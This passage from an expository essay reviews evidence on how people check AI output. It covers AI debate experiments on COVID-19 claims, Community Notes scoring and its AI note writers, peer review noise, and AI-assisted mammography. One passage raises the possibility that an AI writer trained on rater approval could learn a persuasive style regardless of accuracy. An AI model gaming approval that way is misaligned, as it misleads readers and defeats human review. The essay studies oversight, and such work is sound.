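Opposing arguments can also come from AI instead of other people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones.

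Participants first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In some sessions, they then questioned two copies of GPT-4o, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In other sessions, they questioned a single copy, which argued for the right answer about half the time. After three rounds, participants in both kinds of session answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

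| Participants' views | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

People with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

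Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may reduce the difference in performance between mainstream participants and sceptics. After a debate, mainstream participants' odds of a correct answer were 1.10 times those of sceptics (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). After hearing from a single adviser, the odds were 0.70 times those of sceptics (0.42 to 1.10). But a direct test of whether debate changed the effect of belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The two groups had also started within about four points of each other, so there was little difference to reduce. A person's general view of the pandemic seems to have been a poor predictor of how well they judged claims about cloth masks.

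The first answers measure prior belief better because they concern the claim itself. The next table shows how many people ended up right, calculated from the researchers' figures on how often people changed their minds.

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 69% |
| Wrong | 45% | 46% |

Debate did better than a single adviser only because people who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. It did not correct more wrong answers. Final answers therefore depended more on first answers after a debate. The gap between people who started right and those who started wrong was 40 points after a debate and 23 points after a single adviser.

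Among people who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their answer but only 33% of those with high confidence. The difference could be due to either confirmation bias or sound reasoning, as with the confident property experts.

People were also better at judging how sure to be after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. This was measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

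The comparison put the single adviser at a disadvantage because it was wrong half the time, and few people would consult a system that unreliable. Final answers were right 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate, if people had reacted to it in the same way. Debate therefore looks most useful when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or when the AI is unreliable on the questions that matter.

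It also helped that one debater always argued for the correct answer. Two explanations of a refused loan can both misdescribe the system, and then an officer judging a debate between them would have no correct side to choose.

### How discussion changes a judgement

Researchers have proposed several ways in which talking can spoil or improve a decision. The experiments support some of them better than others.

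A second reviewer may add little if each person checks less because the other is there. Suppose a bank officer working alone checks 60% of refusal letters against the application, and so misses 40%. If a second officer independently checked 60%, the share that neither checks would fall to 16%. But if both officers check only 37%, that share is about 40%, the same as for one officer working alone. This could explain why crews in the crew experiment missed as many problems as people working alone. The result fits equally well with both crew members staying alert but watching the same display. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record what each person checked.

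Another problem is that the first speaker sets the answer. An officer with a weak opinion hears a colleague agree with the system and decides not to raise a doubt. The next officer hears two people who seem to agree and has more reason to keep quiet, so the group ends up looking unanimous on the basis of one person's hunch. In the 2023 reoffending experiment, the AI was in effect the first speaker, because the chatroom displayed its prediction above everyone's messages. According to the logs, groups often started from that prediction. But individuals also saw the prediction first, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the order mattered. The puzzle experiment varied the order, and the groups that saw the chatbot's answer first did slightly better. But they also had twice as long to discuss it, and there were only a few groups of each kind.

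Facts that everyone in a group knows can also displace facts that only one member knows, partly because shared facts have more chances to be mentioned. If each of three officers has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. The shared fact may then seem more important because others can confirm it. The puzzle and reoffending experiments cannot test this, because all the members of a group saw the same material. That also limited what they could gain from talking, since nobody had new facts to contribute.

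*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies groups choosing between job applicants when some information is public and some is private. A language model acts as devil's advocate. It is instructed to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give one member strong reasons for the rival. It must not mention which information is private. A prompt like this could bring a neglected fact into the conversation even if the member doesn't realise that nobody else knows it.

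The best-supported mechanism is that dissent makes people re-examine the AI's advice. People spent longer on film reviews when their peers often disagreed with the AI, and groups wrote about 200 more words when a devil's advocate kept challenging the AI's predictions. But re-examining the advice did not reliably help them tell right from wrong. With the film reviews, it mostly made them more suspicious of both. Opposing arguments did help in the COVID-19 experiment, perhaps because the debaters had sources to cite and participants could question them.

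### Group size and differences in belief

These experiments mostly compare one person with several, or a group with and without an extra voice. The researchers did not choose group members for their opposed beliefs, so a group could consist of three people who all distrust the self-employed. The results are therefore more about group size than diversity of belief.

In one analysis, Chiang and colleagues looked at differences within groups. Before the 2023 experiment, participants judged eight defendants without AI, which showed whether they treated race and the seriousness of the charge as signs of higher or lower risk. In 13 of the 92 groups, no two members had the same pattern of beliefs about these two factors. These groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, but they were not significantly more accurate.

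The researchers warn against reading much into 13 groups. Group size is another reason for caution, because a pair needed only one clash of beliefs to count as diverse, while a trio needed three. The diverse groups were therefore probably mostly pairs, and may have relied on the AI less because they were smaller.

Rahman and colleagues recruited people for their opposed beliefs, but each participant judged alone, without meeting anyone from the other side. A direct test would record people's beliefs about a question, then randomly assign them to like-minded or mixed groups of the same size. If mixed groups caught more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, the benefit would have to come from the mixture of beliefs.

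## Reviewers who judge separately and hold different views

If reviewers judge separately, nobody can defer to the first speaker, and an organisation can combine their verdicts afterwards. Good evidence shows that several separate reviewers give less noisy verdicts than one. Weaker evidence, most of it from social media, suggests that reviewers with opposed views correct a bias that like-minded reviewers would share. Hardly anyone has tested whether either benefit extends to AI explanations.

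### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest working system that relies on reviewers with opposing views is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

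In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original method, named after an early version of the system. It predicts every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a positive or negative number that the system works out from the ratings alone. People who rate the same notes alike get similar numbers. When a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note term covers the helpfulness that the rater's leniency and viewpoint do not explain. Only the note term counts towards publication, and in the original version it had to reach 0.40.

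Suppose the general level is 0.2, all the rater terms are zero, and every rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the −1 side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. This note stays hidden because its note term is too low. The second note has the same overall approval but passes because both sides like it.

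A note that only one side has rated does even worse. When the system fits the formula, it penalises large values, and the penalty on note terms is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints. The best fit therefore attributes most one-sided approval to viewpoint. If ten people on the −1 side all liked a note and nobody on the other side had seen it, its note term would be only about 0.13. The current system has extra models and filters but still uses this basic idea.

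### Does it beat an ordinary vote?

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared the method with a simple rule that selected any note with at least 84% approval. They surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a potentially misleading tweet with a note and others the tweet alone. Notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the simple rule. Republicans in particular found the new method's notes more helpful.

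The team used this survey to choose between several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result probably includes some luck. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%. That survey tested only notes that the algorithm had scored highly, so it can't show whether they were still better than notes chosen by a simple vote.

When the two sides disagree, the method withholds a verdict instead of averaging their opinions into a compromise. This protects the public from one-sided notes but also hides some good ones.

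### Partisan ratings

The raters have strong biases and mostly approve of notes that correct their opponents. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted the formula to the public data on 1.9 million notes. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had viewpoint scores on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats had scores on the other.

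A small group also does much of the rating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active contributors are considerably more polarised than the rest. More ratings from them would add little diversity.

Partisan people can still be right. An article by MIT Sloan describes a study in which professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors on 86% of the tweets, though this is a generous test because only one of several fact-checkers had to agree. Cameron Martel, who worked on the study, thinks partisanship can be useful because it motivates people to check posts they would otherwise ignore.

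### Useful notes that nobody sees

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had publicly shown only 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading. It had rejected 2.8% and left the other 85.2% undecided. Around the 2024 US election, it showed 6.9% of the notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same period. It showed 39% of notes about scams and fraud, which hardly divide people politically.

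These figures don't show how many useful notes X withheld, because many of the hidden ones may be wrong or unnecessary. Starting with posts known to be misleading is more informative. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* looked at 894 tweets European fact-checkers had identified as misinformation around the 2024 European elections. Only 11.7% had a Community Note or another warning label, although 19.5% had disappeared from the platform. Even this doesn't show that the rating rule was responsible, because some of the tweets may never have had a good note.

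Notes often stay undecided because too few people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. More raters would help with these notes, but not with those on which the two sides have already disagreed.

Variation in leniency can also hide good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used simulated notes and raters, so it was known which notes were really helpful. When every rater rated every note, the system hid 1.3% of the helpful notes. With sparser ratings and raters who differed greatly in how readily they called notes helpful, it hid more than 80%. The second figure comes from an extreme setting, so it isn't an estimate of how many good notes X hides.

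People can also disagree about more than left-right politics. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a second viewpoint number, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also did not divide people on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided people most on that scale.

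Adding a second scale would not in itself lead X to publish these divisive notes, because their note terms were low in both versions of the formula. X could see that a group of people found the notes helpful, but would still have to decide whether that was enough. Some of the notes may also be less helpful.

The loan officers would face the same difficulty. The bank could require that an explanation be approved both by officers who distrust the system and by officers who like it. One-sided explanations would rarely pass, but the bank would get no verdict on many of the most disputed refusals. Two officers who disagree about the system might also share a suspicion of the self-employed, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that refusing a self-employed applicant was fair.

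### AI writers and human raters

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. That autumn, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, one AI writer run by the Community Notes team produced 52% of the notes X showed.

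A note gives a written reason for thinking a post is misleading, so this is probably the largest example of people with opposed views reviewing reasons written by AI. But it does not test faithfulness, because the notes explain only what is wrong with a post, and raters cannot see how the AI system reached its conclusion.

Studies disagree about whether AI-written notes are more likely to appear.

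| Source | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first row comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months of notes by 24 AI accounts. AI and human writers mostly worked on different posts, so the AI systems may have had easier ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) also looked at notes that an AI system drafts and people help revise. X showed only 1.8% of these notes, but at least half of them had five or fewer raters.

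In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes written by their own AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because X let AI systems see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The AI notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better (0.21 against 0.18).

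The AI notes' advantage depended on the rater's politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X labels AI notes as such, so some of these differences could reflect raters' opinions of AI rather than of the notes.

Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI-written notes. No similar check of the AI-written notes seems to exist.

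Human raters have caught some AI errors. CJR found a note that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021, and raters kept it hidden. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a viral claim about suspicious vote counts, posted with a screenshot. X's AI tool for collaborative notes confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but did not check the claim itself. Raters did not reach consensus on that note either, and the tool later corrected it.

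An error in a hidden note can still spread. Another AI-drafted note wrongly said that a video of a 2025 protest dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim after a screenshot spread.

These cases show that raters catch some mistakes, but not what share they miss. If a note's mistake convinced both sides, the note would be published as helpful. This is a particular concern with AI writers because developers can train them on approval. The Community Notes team trained its writer on past ratings to write notes people would find helpful, and the writer deletes notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. If some style of writing persuades both sides whether or not the note is accurate, this process would favour that style. There is no evidence that this has happened, but rising approval would not rule it out.

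Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. R Street Institute found that raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the rejected notes were accurate corrections of jokes. A loan officer could make the same complaint about an explanation that is true but irrelevant to the applicant's question.

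### Panels that do not choose their cases

Community Notes contributors choose which posts to check, so partisanship can also influence that choice. Martel (2024) warns that people may use such a system to target their opponents' posts rather than inaccurate ones. An organisation can avoid this by assigning cases to a balanced panel.

Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) tested panels of people with different political views, using 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 ordinary Americans saw only headlines and opening sentences before rating the articles' accuracy. The average ratings of small panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

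This is good evidence that a few lay people can replace some expensive expert work. It is less clear how much the political balance contributed, because averaging several people's ratings also reduces noise. Researchers need to compare balanced panels with one-sided panels of the same size to separate these effects. The standard is also fairly easy to reach because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other, so a panel can match them without being right about every article.

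The result may not carry over to explanations of how an AI system works. Many people know enough about the news to suspect a false headline, but few have comparable knowledge of how a scoring system calculates a loan applicant's chance of default, and averaging their guesses would not give them that knowledge.

### Reviewers of research

Scientific journals and conferences have used separate reviewers for much longer, and a few have tested how well it works. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent manuscripts to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. All the manuscripts described the same experimental procedure, but some reported results that supported the reviewers' likely theoretical views, while others reported contradictory results, mixed results or no results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted those views. They also agreed poorly with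 one another.

Mahoney's experiment is strong evidence of bias because every version had the same procedure, so the versions that reviewers disliked could not have had a worse one. Adding more reviewers from the same specialised journal might not have corrected the bias, because such reviewers tend to have similar training and theories. Mahoney did not test whether reviewers from a rival school would have corrected it.

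NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has measured noise more directly. In 2014, the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 26% of them. In 2021, they did the same with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. If the committees had accepted a similar share of papers at random, a little over one in five, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, at least half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

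Each committee's decision already combined several reviewers' opinions, so averaging a few opinions can still leave a lot of noise. The experiments do not show which committee was right, because research papers have no agreed correct score. They also would not reveal any bias that the two committees shared.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and reports similar disagreement. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Even on these, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final label only 77% of the time.

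Discussing proposals and selecting confident answers both tend to raise agreement, so agreement is probably lower when researchers judge ordinary proposals separately. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have produced better research, so an unusual proposal that most researchers underrate would be labelled the worse one.

### Replacing one of two radiologists with AI

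Mammograms are a better test of whether extra reviewers help, because doctors can often find out later who had cancer. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading mainly protects against noise, since one radiologist might catch a small tumour that the other overlooks. Radiologists with similar training may still miss the same hard cases.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a screening procedure that needs fewer readings by radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes the procedure, in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial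 randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 women, so chance could easily produce the 12% reduction that news reports described. The trial was designed to test whether the AI arrangement was worse than two radiologists, and the result is good evidence that it was not.

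There is firmer evidence of an improvement in the share of cancers detected. Epocrates reports that screening with two radiologists detected 73.8% of cancers, and screening with AI detected significantly more (p = 0.031). Both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Ecancer describes an earlier analysis in which the AI arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

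The AI system therefore seems to have contributed something that the second radiologist did not. It may have flagged tumours that both radiologists would have missed, or helped by sending the riskiest mammograms to two people. The trial compared whole procedures, so its main results can't separate these explanations. The trial also measured whether people found cancer, not whether they correctly judged the AI's reasons.

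### Does an AI reviewer make different mistakes?

An AI reviewer helps most if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the people it joins. Berger and colleagues found in their research on hybrid tie-breaking that cases that misled the AI often misled people too. The mammogram trial is more encouraging, but it used an AI system built for a well-defined task.

Judging research proposals seems much harder for AI. The best model in Baig and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, a little under two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose two researchers who each match the label 77% of the time add this model as a third voter. If all their errors were independent, the majority would match the label 81% of the time, compared with 87% if the third voter were another such researcher.

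Reviewers are probably less independent than assumed, particularly when one AI system reviews another's writing. The Community Notes team runs an AI writer with several AI checkers, which look for weak sources, repeated mistakes and notes that raters are unlikely to approve. In June 2026, about one in five of its first drafts reached human raters. The main writing models are versions of Grok, and so is the checker that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. That checker could miss the same mistakes that the writing models miss, though Miller and colleagues did not compare it with one from another company.

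Human raters then approved about 9% of the notes the AI checkers accepted. The other 91% can't all be counted as the checkers' errors, because the writer deleted some of these notes early and others may not have had enough ratings. Measuring the checkers' errors would require investigating a random sample of the notes they accepted and rejected.

Explanations call for further caution because, in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, AI judges were about twice as susceptible as people to arguments for wrong answers. An AI reviewer with that weakness would agree with people most readily when an explanation was persuasive and wrong. The bank could test for this by mixing refusal letters it knows to be false into a normal batch. Officers with different views of the system and an AI reviewer would each judge the letters separately. The AI would be worth adding if it caught false letters that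 the officers missed.
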